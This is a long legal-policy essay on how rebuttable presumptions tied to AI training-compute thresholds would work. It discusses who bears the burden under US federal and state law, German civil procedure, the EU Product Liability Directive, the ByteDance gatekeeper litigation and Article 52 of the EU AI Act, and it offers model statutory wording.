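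Suppose a federal agency with general powers over AI safety issues a regulation presuming that every model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the developer proves otherwise. It then holds a hearing on an order against the developer of the 3 × 10^25 model. Because the agency is the proponent of that order, the Act gives it the burden of persuasion, and a regulation can't shift that burden to the developer. O'Connor worried that each agency would otherwise choose for itself who had to persuade. At most, the agency could keep a presumption that shifts the burden of production, and it would still lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

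Congress can change that result by statute, but should do so plainly. The Department had relied on a regulation that gave claimants "the benefit of all reasonable doubt", and the Court found it too ambiguous, partly because it never mentioned burdens. A statutory presumption that does not mention burdens has stronger support, because the Attorney General's 1947 manual on the Act, which Souter quoted, treats statutes that establish presumptions as one way of altering the ordinary burden. The manual does not specify which burden such a statute alters, so a developer would still argue that it was only production.

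Congress could also put every model above the threshold in the regulated class by definition and require a developer to apply to leave it. The developer would then be the proponent of the order it wants. O'Connor thought it perfectly compatible with the Act for a licence applicant to bear the burden of persuasion. But the statute should make clear that the developer is the applicant. Two New York bar associations complained in 1945 that the "proponent" in a licensing case might be the applicant or the agency, depending on which order the agency finally issued.

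A third route is to make weak capability a defence. In an earlier labour case, the National Labor Relations Board first required proof that hostility to a union had contributed to a worker's dismissal, then required the employer to prove that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. The Court confirmed in *Greenwich Collieries* that this was lawful, because the employer had to persuade the Board only of its own defence. An AI agency could use the same structure if Congress regulated all models above 10^25 FLOP and listed weak capability as a defence. If Congress regulated only "models with high-impact capabilities", the agency would have to prove capability as part of its case, and could not make weak capability a defence by regulation.

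All of this concerns formal hearings, which an agency must decide on a record of evidence. This part of the Act doesn't govern the many decisions agencies make less formally, which is one more reason for Congress to assign the burden itself.

### When an agency invents the presumption

An agency's presumption must be rational even if it shifts only the burden of production. Two decisions of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, show how much that requires.

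The first is *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Department of Transportation*, a 1997 case reproduced on FindLaw. Shippers of hazardous chemicals must tighten every closure on a railway tank car before it leaves. Inspectors had found loose closures more than 23,000 times between 1989 and 1995, so the Department of Transportation decided to presume that if a closure was loose, the shipper had not inspected the car properly. At first, the shipper could rebut this presumption only with evidence of abnormal treatment, such as a derailment or vandalism. After the industry sued, the Department allowed a wider range of evidence and explained that it would keep the burden of persuasion.

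The court upheld the revised rule. Closures had to be a kind that would not work loose on a normal journey, so if one was loose, either nobody had tightened it or something unusual had happened on the way. The judges did not ask for statistics on how often each explanation was true, because the rule moved only the burden of production. But they required that shippers remain free to use any evidence, including evidence of a proper inspection. They took that requirement from the 1910 Mississippi railway case, in which the Supreme Court warned that a presumption must not shut out a party's defence.

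The mining industry fared better in the D.C. Circuit's *National Mining Association v. Bruce Babbitt* (1999). The Interior Department presumed that an underground mine had caused any damage to a house from "earth movement" within a certain area, normally bounded by a line running upward and outward from the edge of the mine at 30 degrees from the vertical. Deeper mines therefore had wider areas, although everyone seemed to agree that they were less likely to damage buildings. The government's lawyers could not explain which earth movements counted, and argued instead that damage inside the area was possible. The court held that the basic fact must make the presumed fact more likely than not, and it struck the rule down. It added that moving the burden of production can at some point amount to moving the burden of persuasion, but did not decide where that point is.

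A compute threshold has a clearer trigger than "earth movement", provided the rule defines how to count compute. Its weakness is that the presumed fact may be improbable. If more than 200 models have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, as projected, and 30 of them can match the leaders, a presumption that a model above that figure has high-impact capabilities would be right about 15% of the time. Congress might still be able to adopt it, since legislatures may create presumptions for reasons of policy under the 1997 opinion, but an agency could not under the 1999 test. An agency that sets a threshold by regulation therefore has to keep raising it or expect a court to strike it down.

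A published presumption may also no longer be in force, so its status is worth checking. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Interior Department's mining office suspended its presumption in December 1999 but left the words in the Code of Federal Regulations, where they remained more than 25 years later even though nobody could enforce them.

### State courts

Several states follow the federal default, and some have written it more carefully. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2018) shifts only the burden of production, but it also settles two questions that Congress left to judges. The opponent meets the burden with evidence that would let reasonable minds conclude that the presumed fact does not exist. If the opponent falls short, the court must treat the presumed fact as proved. Minnesota reaches much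 the same result, though the comment published by the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes makes an exception for statutes that give a presumption a different effect.

North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally*, by contrast, requires the opponent to prove that the presumed fact is more probably false than true. If Minnesota and North Dakota enacted the same AI statute, creating a "rebuttable presumption" without specifying which burden shifts, a developer whose evidence exactly balanced the regulator's would win in Minnesota and lose in North Dakota.

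California has both kinds. Its legislature declined to choose between Thayer and Morgan. Instead, as Méndez describes, section 601 of the Evidence Code separates conclusive presumptions from rebuttable ones and divides the rebuttable ones into two classes. Under section 602, a statute that makes one fact "prima facie evidence" of another creates a rebuttable presumption. The remaining four sections define the two classes and their effects.

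| | Sections 603 and 604 | Sections 605 and 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden that moves | Production | Persuasion |
| Purpose | Only to help decide the lawsuit | Some public policy beyond the lawsuit |
| Listed examples | A properly posted letter arrived; a document bears its true date | A person missing for five years is dead; someone who broke a safety ordinance was careless |
| If the evidence is evenly balanced | The party relying on the presumption loses | The party opposing it loses |

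Suppose California replaced its conclusive threshold with one sentence: "A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is rebuttably presumed to have dangerous capabilities." The sentence doesn't classify the presumption, and the code's lists include nothing like it, so a judge would have to decide what purpose the presumption serves.

The developer would cite the official comment on section 603, which describes presumptions for cases where the presumed fact is likely to be true or where the opponent has much easier access to the evidence. Those are the main reasons legislators give for presuming dangerous capability from compute. Access to evidence was also Morgan's strongest argument for moving the burden of persuasion, but the Californian drafters thought it justified moving only the burden of production. The developer would also argue that the judge should consider the purpose of the presumption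 rather than that of the whole statute. Every safety statute serves a public policy, so if that were enough, nearly every presumption in one would fall under section 605.

The regulator would reply by citing the presumption about safety ordinances. A driver who breaks the speed limit must prove that doing so was reasonable, even though speeding is also good evidence of carelessness. According to the comment on section 605, a presumption can shift the burden of persuasion even when it rests on a logical inference, and the absence of such an inference is a strong sign that the presumption shifts that burden. Oddly, this means that as more ordinary models pass a fixed compute threshold and the inference from compute to capability weakens, the argument for putting the burden of persuasion on the developer gets stronger.

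A Californian judge would probably choose section 605 if the legislature stated in its findings that the state should not take chances with models nobody understands. If the legislature cited only that compute is easy to count and that developers hold the test results, section 603 would fit better. Under section 605, the developer of the 3 × 10^25 model would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, California's default standard, that the model's capability is weak. Florida also sorts its presumptions into two kinds, according to The Evidence Code, a law firm's guide.

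In California's Evidence Code, "burden of proof" means only the burden of persuasion. Méndez criticises this usage because lawyers from elsewhere will read the term as covering both production and persuasion. A Californian presumption "affecting the burden of proof" therefore moves the burden of persuasion.

### SB 813 and presumptions in the developer's favour

So far the presumption has always worked against the developer, but California spent much of 2025 considering one that would have worked in the developer's favour. The law firm Pillsbury described an early version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, under which private bodies would certify AI systems and certified developers would have an affirmative defence to certain claims. By May 2025 the bill had replaced that defence with a presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate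 Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

That change greatly weakened the developer's protection, because an affirmative defence could have defeated a claim even after the injured person had proved carelessness. A presumption of reasonable care would only require the injured person to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury of it, and section 521 of the Evidence Code already requires that. The presumption could have mattered only in unusual cases, for example if the developer had also broken a safety law and so faced a conflicting presumption of negligence. North Dakota's Rule 301 resolves such conflicts in favour of the presumption founded on weightier policy.

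SB 813, as enacted, contains no presumption. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to set requirements for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems for developers who want an assessment. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can offer the audit as evidence and the jury can decide how much weight to give it, but neither burden moves. Summaries of the bill from 2025 are out of date on this point.

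Other legislatures have kept presumptions of this kind. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, contains a rebuttable presumption that a person used the reasonable care the act requires. The presumption has no basic fact, so the defendant benefits from it without having to prove anything. It works like the presumption of innocence, as a reminder that the state has to prove its case. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI systems, in its original form, presumed reasonable care if the developer had complied with the act. Colorado legislators postponed that law before it took effect, so anyone relying on it should check the current text. Neither provision specifies which burden it moves, but this matters little because the state would normally have to produce evidence and persuade the court anyway.

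A law's failure to say which burden moves matters much more when the presumption is against a developer, who would otherwise have nothing to prove. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no such presumption, because all three use conclusive thresholds.

### Germany: proving the contrary or shaking the inference

German law separates two things that American lawyers would both call presumptions. The first is the statutory presumption, which the other side may rebut by proving the contrary, unless the statute provides otherwise, under section 292 of the Code of Civil Procedure. For example, the Civil Code presumes that whoever possesses a movable thing owns it. Someone who disputes this has to prove that the possessor is not the owner, and loses if the judge can't decide.

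That resembles Morgan's rule, but it is stricter. By default, a party with the burden of proof in a German civil court must convince the judge to a degree of certainty that is good enough for practical life, even if some doubt remains. This is a higher standard than preponderance of the evidence. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the model lacked high-impact capabilities, its developer would rebut the presumption in an American court applying Morgan's rule, but would fail to rebut a statutory presumption in a German court.

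The second is prima facie evidence, or *Anscheinsbeweis*, which German judges developed themselves. It applies when the facts fit a typical course of events. If one car runs into the back of another, the court infers that the driver behind was inattentive or too close. That driver can defeat the inference by showing a serious possibility that something else happened, such as the car in front having just cut in, and doesn't have to prove careful driving. The injured party must then prove fault in the ordinary way.

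This is close to Thayer's rule, but improves on it by requiring the driver to prove that the other car cut in, unless nobody disputes it. Under Thayer's rule, the same testimony would only have to be adequate assuming it was believed. The employer's story in *McIver v. Schwartz* would have failed the proof requirement, because neither judge nor jury believed it. A drafter who likes Thayer's rule but worries about false or worthless reports could add the proof requirement to it.

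Section 292 does not govern the AI Act's presumption, because that presumption is in an EU regulation that the Commission applies. Article 52 of the Act has its own wording on rebuttal. The German distinction matters more for the presumptions in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on defective products, because national courts will apply those.

### The Product Liability Directive

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and after a correction in May 2026 it covers products that come onto the market after 8 December. Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Under Article 10, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and several presumptions then help:

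- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.

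The last of these was plainly written with systems like AI in mind. DataGuidance reports that, under recital 48, a claimant should give arguments for why proof is excessively difficult but need not prove the difficulty or explain how the particular AI system works.

Paragraph 5 gives the defendant "the right to rebut" any of these presumptions but does not specify what rebuttal requires. Suppose an AI system that controls a heating boiler causes a fire, and the court presumes a defect because the software is too complex for the claimant to analyse. The manufacturer's expert then testifies that the fire probably started in the wiring, and the court cannot decide whether there was a defect. The claimant wins if rebutting the presumption means proving there was no defect, but if it only means casting doubt on the inference, she has to prove the defect herself, which the court has already accepted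 she can't reasonably be expected to do.

Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it "proves" one of several facts, for example that it never put the product on the market. A manufacturer could argue for the lighter reading on the ground that the legislators would have used "prove" instead of "rebut" if they had meant to require proof.

The heavier reading is more convincing, at least for excessive difficulty and for failure to disclose. A claimant gets the excessive difficulty presumption only because she can't reasonably prove her case, so one expert's doubt should not be enough to make her prove it after all. The disclosure presumption exists to punish a defendant for withholding evidence, and that defendant shouldn't be able to escape it by producing a favourable selection. A German court would probably reach the same result through section 292, since the presumptions will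 be statutory in Germany. The presumption about typical damage is the hardest case, because German judges have used prima facie evidence for typical courses of events.

Courts in other countries may require less to "rebut" the presumption, in which case the same fire would lead to compensation in one country but not in another. Article 3 forbids member states from giving consumers more or less protection than the directive does, so the Court of Justice of the European Union will probably have to settle the point. The legislators could have avoided this by adding a few words on what rebuttal requires.

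### Wording that settles the question

A drafter who wants to keep the word "presume" can still remove the doubt. For a presumption that moves only production, Idaho's rule is the best model:

> The tribunal must presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. This presumption moves only the burden of producing evidence. The developer meets that burden by filing evidence from which a reasonable person could find that the model lacks those capabilities. If the developer does not, the tribunal must find that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the developer does, the presumption ends, and the regulator must prove that the model has those capabilities.

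To copy the German safeguard against worthless reports, replace the third sentence:

> The developer meets that burden by proving facts that show a serious possibility that the model lacks those capabilities.

For a presumption that moves persuasion, the text should name the burden, set the standard and cover agency hearings, so that nobody can use *Greenwich Collieries* against it:

> The tribunal must presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, unless the developer proves that the model more likely than not lacks them. The developer bears the burden of persuasion on this question before any agency or court, whichever party seeks the order, and despite section 556(d) of title 5 of the United States Code.

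A state legislature would leave out the reference to title 5. In California, it should also say that the presumption is one "affecting the burden of proof" or, for the lighter version, "affecting the burden of producing evidence", so that judges don't have to guess its purpose.

In a European directive, the choice fits into the sentence that grants the right to rebut. The first of these requires proof of the contrary, and the second lets the defendant shake the inference:

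> The defendant may rebut the presumption only by proving that the presumed fact is untrue.

> The defendant may rebut the presumption by proving facts that make another explanation a serious possibility. The claimant must then prove the presumed fact.

Some drafters will decide that they don't want a presumption after all, as California's legislators did with SB 813. They should write that down too, because a court may otherwise read one into a sentence about "prima facie evidence":

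> The tribunal may treat training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. This section creates no presumption and moves no burden.

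## Setting how strong the rebuttal must be

After choosing which burden moves, a drafter can still make the presumption easy or almost impossible to rebut by choosing the standard the developer has to meet. The clauses drafted so far set three standards: evidence from which a reasonable person could find for the developer, proof of a serious possibility, and proof that something is more likely than not. The EU courts have added a fourth, a "high degree of plausibility", and the Commission now applies a very similar standard to AI models.

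Every standard sets how sure the decision-maker must be and what the decision-maker must be sure of. For example, a regulator can be very sure that there are good reasons to doubt a model's strength and still think the model is probably strong. Lawyers mostly argue about how sure the regulator must be, but in the European cases, what the regulator must be sure of often matters more.

### Six standards from weakest to strongest

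The table applies six standards to the developer whose model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and who has filed one report of low benchmark scores.

| Standard | What the developer must show | Is the single report enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence | Evidence that, if believed, would let a reasonable person find that the model lacks high-impact capabilities | Yes, unless it is very thin |
| Serious doubt | Facts that make it a serious possibility that the model lacks them | Yes, if the tribunal accepts that the tests were fair |
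| High degree of plausibility | Strong, well-supported reasons to doubt that compute is a good guide to this model | Probably not, if it leaves out obvious tests |
| Preponderance | That the model more likely than not lacks them | Only if it outweighs the compute figure |
| Clear and convincing evidence | That the model is distinctly more likely than not to lack them | Very unlikely without independent tests |
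| Ruling the danger out | That the model cannot have them | No |

It is uncertain where "high degree of plausibility" belongs in this order, because it requires high confidence in a modest claim, that the presumption is open to question. Suppose the tribunal finds the developer's reasons for doubt solid and well documented, but thinks it only 40% likely that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer has arguably met the "high degree of plausibility" standard, but it would lose under a preponderance standard. If "open to question" means "probably wrong", however, the standard belongs above preponderance.

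No developer could meet the last standard, because a tester can report only that its attempts to find a capability failed, and someone may later find a better way to use the model. A rebuttable presumption with that standard is in effect a conclusive rule, and a legislature that wants a conclusive rule should write one explicitly, as California did.

The costs of the two possible mistakes suggest how high to set the standard. As before, let *H* be the loss from regulating a harmless model and *D* the loss from releasing a dangerous one without regulation. Let *q* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Exempting the model then costs (1 − *q*) × *D* on average, and regulating it costs *q* × *H*. Exemption is the cheaper choice only if

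*q* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If releasing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one are equally bad, the developer should have to show that its model is just over 50% likely to be safe, which is a preponderance of the evidence. If releasing a dangerous model is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%, which is roughly clear and convincing evidence. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%, and hardly any developer will meet it.

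The formula gives a figure below 50% only if over-regulation is the worse mistake. So a legislature that worries more about dangerous models than about over-regulation has no reason to decide the case on serious doubt alone. It may still have a reason to open an investigation on that basis. A low standard works well for deciding whether a developer gets a proper investigation, provided the regulator then makes the final decision on a higher standard. The leading European case is about a low initial standard of this kind.

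### ByteDance and the "high degree of plausibility"

That case concerns TikTok, not an AI model. The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers. A company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, provides a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users, and enjoys an entrenched and durable position. None of these is easy to measure, so the Act presumes each of them from figures, which the General Court of the European Union's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) sets out:

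- *Significant impact.* The company had a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a worldwide market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- *Important gateway.* The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year.
- *Entrenched position.* The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

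These figures are basic facts in the same sense as training compute, and the three requirements are presumed facts. A company that exceeds the figures may file arguments against the presumptions with its notification. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission may reject them at once. If they do, the Commission may open a *market investigation*, a longer inquiry into whether the company is a gatekeeper.

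TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022. Its owner, ByteDance, notified the Commission in July 2023 and argued that it was not a gatekeeper despite its size. It said that most of its market value came from China and that its European turnover was low. It also said that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, belonged to no wider family of connected products, and did not lock users in, since many also used other networks ("multi-homing"). ByteDance described itself as a challenger whose rivals had already copied its short videos. The Commission rejected these arguments without an investigation and designated ByteDance a gatekeeper in September 2023.

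ByteDance then sued in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, complaining among other things that the Commission had set the standard of proof too high. The Commission had written in one paragraph of its decision that ByteDance needed "convincing" evidence. ByteDance argued that doubts, or prima facie evidence (evidence good enough at first sight), should be enough to get an investigation. The Commission replied that it had meant nothing special by the word, since evidence must be convincing under any standard before anyone can draw conclusions from it.

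In paragraphs 57 to 72, the judges held that the legislature itself had set the standard by requiring sufficiently substantiated arguments that manifestly call the presumptions into question. The Commission would have gone beyond the Act if it had demanded evidence that rebutted a presumption "once and for all". But the word "convincing" appeared only once in the Commission's decision, and the rest of the decision showed that it had used the right test.

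They also rejected ByteDance's version. They read the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" as setting a high standard, so a company's arguments must be capable of showing "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question. Mere doubts or prima facie evidence are not enough.

The General Court therefore ruled out the lowest standards in the table and the highest one, leaving a wide range between them. It did not have to be more exact, partly because of how ByteDance argued its case. ByteDance pointed out that in other decisions the Commission had distinguished arguments that manifestly call a presumption into question, which lead to an investigation, from arguments that "clearly and comprehensively" disprove it, which lead to immediate acceptance. The judges found this irrelevant because the Commission had not rejected ByteDance's arguments for failing to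 meet the stricter test.

The Act's preamble gives the company the burden of "adducing evidence" that a presumption should not apply. An American lawyer would read that as a burden of production only. But the judges wrote that the company bears the "burden of proof", and they required much more from it than evidence that might be believed.

#### A presumption must be open to rebuttal in fact

Paragraph 50 is the most useful part of the judgment for a developer. The preamble to the Act lists what the Commission should consider when a company tries to rebut a presumption. For the presumption of an entrenched position, it lists only the number of years the company has met the user thresholds. But the Act presumes an entrenched position because the company has met them for three years. If nothing else counted, no company could rebut the presumption in practice, so the judges refused to read the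 Act that way.

They treated the list as a set of examples, so a company may rely on any evidence that relates directly to a presumption, numerical or not. Evidence about market definition or the efficiencies a company's behaviour produces is still excluded as irrelevant under the preamble.

#### Why ByteDance lost

The judges found ByteDance's evidence too weak. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Digital Markets Act* (2024), TikTok had grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years, and young people spent more time on it than on other networks. TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but had since strengthened its position even though Meta and Alphabet launched copies. The Commission had made some errors in assessing the arguments, but none changed the result.

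One of those errors bears on compute thresholds. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a commentary on the later appeal, the Commission had treated ByteDance's low European turnover as irrelevant because the company met the alternative test of market value. The judges disagreed, holding that a company could use low turnover, together with other arguments, to show that its worldwide value did not reflect any real potential to earn money from European users. But pointing out that the value came from China wasn't enough, because ByteDance could still spend that money in Europe. It had to show that something prevented this, and it had filed no such evidence.

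A developer could easily make the same mistake by arguing that a third of its 3 × 10^25 FLOP went into a training phase that largely failed. That describes only where the compute went. Under the reasoning in ByteDance's case, the developer would also have to show that the model gained little from the compute as a whole, most obviously with evidence of what the model can do.

### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in Case C-627/24 P. At the hearing on 12 May 2026, ByteDance told the judges that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not prove it wrong (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*).

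According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, ByteDance based that claim on reading the Act as containing two tests. To escape designation, a company must demonstrate that, exceptionally, it does not meet the requirements for a gatekeeper. To get an investigation, it need only file arguments that are backed by evidence and bear on the presumption, even if they are not conclusive. ByteDance argued that the General Court had merged the two tests and so required a company seeking an investigation to prove what it should have to prove only to escape designation.

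The Commission answered that there was one standard and the burden stayed with the company throughout, even during an investigation. The judges asked ByteDance whether its two tests would not produce the same results in practice. The commentator also suspected they would, but thought ByteDance had a point about what the rebuttal should target. A company has one chance to file its evidence and can't know in advance how much the Commission will want, so it makes sense to attack the presumption at the start and the designation later.

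ByteDance's lawyer also told the 15 judges that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users were on several platforms, and a lawyer for the Commission replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). Both claims can be true, which is a problem for ByteDance because its argument has to be manifest.

On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court to dismiss the appeal. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard but called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. He said the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Schrepel, a critic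 of the Digital Markets Act, places this standard above the doubts that ByteDance wanted to rely on and below the near-certainty that the Act's wording seemed to require.

The Act provides only that the Commission "may" open an investigation if a company's arguments meet the standard. In Biondi's view, however, the Commission cannot reject such arguments without opening one.

The standard has very little history. Schrepel searched a collection of 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the judgment that ByteDance is appealing. A lawyer trying to determine what the standard requires in an AI case therefore has only ByteDance's failed arguments and Biondi's paraphrase for guidance.

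The Court of Justice had not ruled when Schrepel wrote on 19 October 2026. According to *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, a ruling was expected in the coming months, and the judges follow their advisers' opinions in about four cases out of five. Biondi's opinion covers only the parts of the appeal on which the Court asked for his advice, including the standard of proof.

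### How rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act have ended

A high standard need not mean that every company fails. The commentary from Wolters Kluwer describes three outcomes:

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| The Commission accepted the arguments at once | Samsung's internet browser |
| The Commission rejected them without an investigation | ByteDance's TikTok |
| The Commission investigated, then decided not to designate | Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service; Apple's iMessage |

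At the hearing, the Commission explained that it had skipped the investigation in some cases because the rebuttal was so clearly right. This fits the distinction ByteDance had noticed in the Commission's earlier decisions, where a rebuttal had to meet one standard to get an investigation and a higher one to succeed without it.

Meta's case is similar to ByteDance's. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments about Messenger and Marketplace without an investigation, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Meta Platforms Inc v European Commission* (2026). In June 2026, the court upheld Messenger's designation and annulled Marketplace's. European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* explains that the Commission had not established that Marketplace was an important gateway in its own right, notably because the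 Commission's method of identifying business users no longer fitted Marketplace after Meta changed the service in 2023. That looks more like a failure to prove the basic fact than a successful rebuttal. The annulment also came too late to matter much, since the Commission had lifted the designation a year earlier, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

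Every company that went through a market investigation avoided designation for the service in question, according to the same Wolters Kluwer commentary. But the Commission investigates only if the company's arguments have already met a high standard, so these were the stronger cases, and their success doesn't mean that rebuttals usually succeed when properly examined.

Suppose companies file 20 rebuttals. The Commission rejects 15 as too weak, accepts one immediately and investigates four, all of which succeed. The success rate is 100% among the investigated cases but 25% overall. Even the overall rate would not predict the next company's chance of success, because companies with hopeless arguments may not file rebuttals.

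The sample is also tiny, and three of the four investigated services in the table belong to Microsoft. Opera, a rival browser company, has prompted a challenge to the Microsoft decisions in the General Court, so those outcomes may change. LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) adds that the Commission had spared other services of ByteDance and X, but does not explain by which route.

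The cases show that a company can meet the standard, and that the Commission will sometimes accept a rebuttal without a court forcing it to. They don't support any estimate of how often an AI developer would succeed, particularly because the AI Act doesn't provide for a market investigation.

### The wording of Article 52

EU legislators plainly drew on the Digital Markets Act when they wrote the AI Act. Article 52 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's July 2026 consolidated text, repeats whole phrases from the earlier act's rebuttal clause, and the differences are easy to miss.

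| | Digital Markets Act, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the arguments | "sufficiently substantiated" | "sufficiently substantiated" |
| Expected frequency of success | "exceptionally" | "exceptionally" |
| What the company sets out to demonstrate | That it does not meet the requirements for a gatekeeper | That the model does not present systemic risks |
| Source of the reason | The "circumstances" in which the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
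| Test for rejection | The arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | The arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks |
| Effect of failing the test | The Commission "may" reject the arguments | The Commission "shall" reject them |
| Effect of passing it | The Commission "may" open a market investigation | Not stated |

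Article 52 uses "exceptionally" but not "manifestly." A developer could argue that this lowers the standard, because the General Court relied on both words when it called the standard high.

But that argument doesn't account for the word "demonstrate". In the Digital Markets Act, the word describes what the company ultimately aims to do, while the test for getting past the first stage is whether its arguments call the presumptions into question. In the AI Act, "demonstrate" is part of the test for rejection. A developer that raises strong doubts without resolving them has called something into question but has not demonstrated anything. On this wording, the developer bears the burden of persuasion, although Article 52 does not specify how sure the Commission must be.

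"Specific characteristics" is also narrower than "circumstances". ByteDance could at least argue about its market and its rivals, but a developer has to base its rebuttal on the model itself. Arguing that it has few customers, or that other companies offer similar models, would probably fail.

Paragraph 3 has a gap. It requires the Commission to reject the developer's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated *and* the developer has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risk. Suppose the developer of the 3 × 10^25 model files thorough, honest evidence that leaves the Commission undecided. The developer has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risk, but its arguments are sufficiently substantiated, so paragraph 3 does not require the Commission to reject them.

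The better reading is that a developer loses if its arguments against classification are respectable but inconclusive. Article 51 puts the model in the regulated class, and nothing in Article 52 removes it merely because the developer's arguments were respectable. The developer would argue that it wins because the Commission has no duty to reject those arguments. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission would investigate such a case. The AI Act leaves it to accept or reject the arguments on a file that may be too thin to support either decision.

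A legislature could fill the gap by adding the missing stage:

> The Commission shall accept the provider's arguments if the provider proves that the model more likely than not lacks high-impact capabilities. If the provider shows only a serious possibility that the model lacks them, the Commission shall test the model before deciding.

The first sentence sets the standard for winning and the second sets the standard for getting an investigation, so nobody would have to ask whether one phrase covers both.

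### Presumed capability, rebutted risk

Article 51 presumes that a model has *high-impact capabilities*, but Article 52(2) requires the developer to show that the model does not present *systemic risks*. This mismatch is a bigger problem than Article 52's standard of proof.

Read literally, the paragraph even makes the developer concede the presumed fact. It covers a model "that meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities. The developer may then argue that "although it meets that requirement", the model presents no systemic risks. A developer that wants to argue only that its model lacks high-impact capabilities has no obvious way to do so under this paragraph.

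The developer is instead invited to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities, which would be very hard to show. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the reach of such models or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because either source of impact is enough, a developer that has admitted high-impact capabilities would have to rule out both.

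The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to show the absence of systemic risk by showing the absence of high-impact capabilities. The Commission reasons that systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them can't present those risks. It also interprets the "requirement" that triggers notification as a condition that leads to the presumption, such as the compute threshold, rather than proven capability. On that reading, a developer who notifies the Commission has conceded only the compute figure.

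This is a sensible repair, and probably what the legislators meant. It creates two separate routes out of the regulated class.

On the capability route, the developer argues that its model does not match the most advanced models. The Commission will ask whether the arguments are sufficiently substantiated and manifestly call the presumption into question. This is the Digital Markets Act's test, including the word "manifestly", which Article 52 does not contain. The Commission also copied its sentence on the burden of adducing evidence almost word for word from that Act's preamble. It will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the developer of a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP starts in a better position than the developer of one at 10^27. The level of capability that counts as high-impact will change over time, which raises the question of how to compare a model with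 the most advanced models at the time.

On the risk route, the developer accepts that its model is among the most advanced but argues that it presents no systemic risks. The guidelines for this route mainly rule out arguments based on mitigations, whether in place or planned. If a model refuses to help with weapons only because the developer trained it to refuse, the Commission regards the risk as still present and the refusals as part of how the developer manages it. The refusals count towards the developer's regulatory duties but don't exempt it from them.

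The borrowed test on the capability route could turn out to be more generous than Article 52, because calling a presumption into question, even manifestly, requires less than demonstrating that the model presents no systemic risks. Under the Digital Markets Act, the test only decides whether a company gets an investigation, in which it still carries the burden. The Commission's guidelines provide for no investigation and use the same test for the final decision, so a developer that meets it should leave the regulated class.

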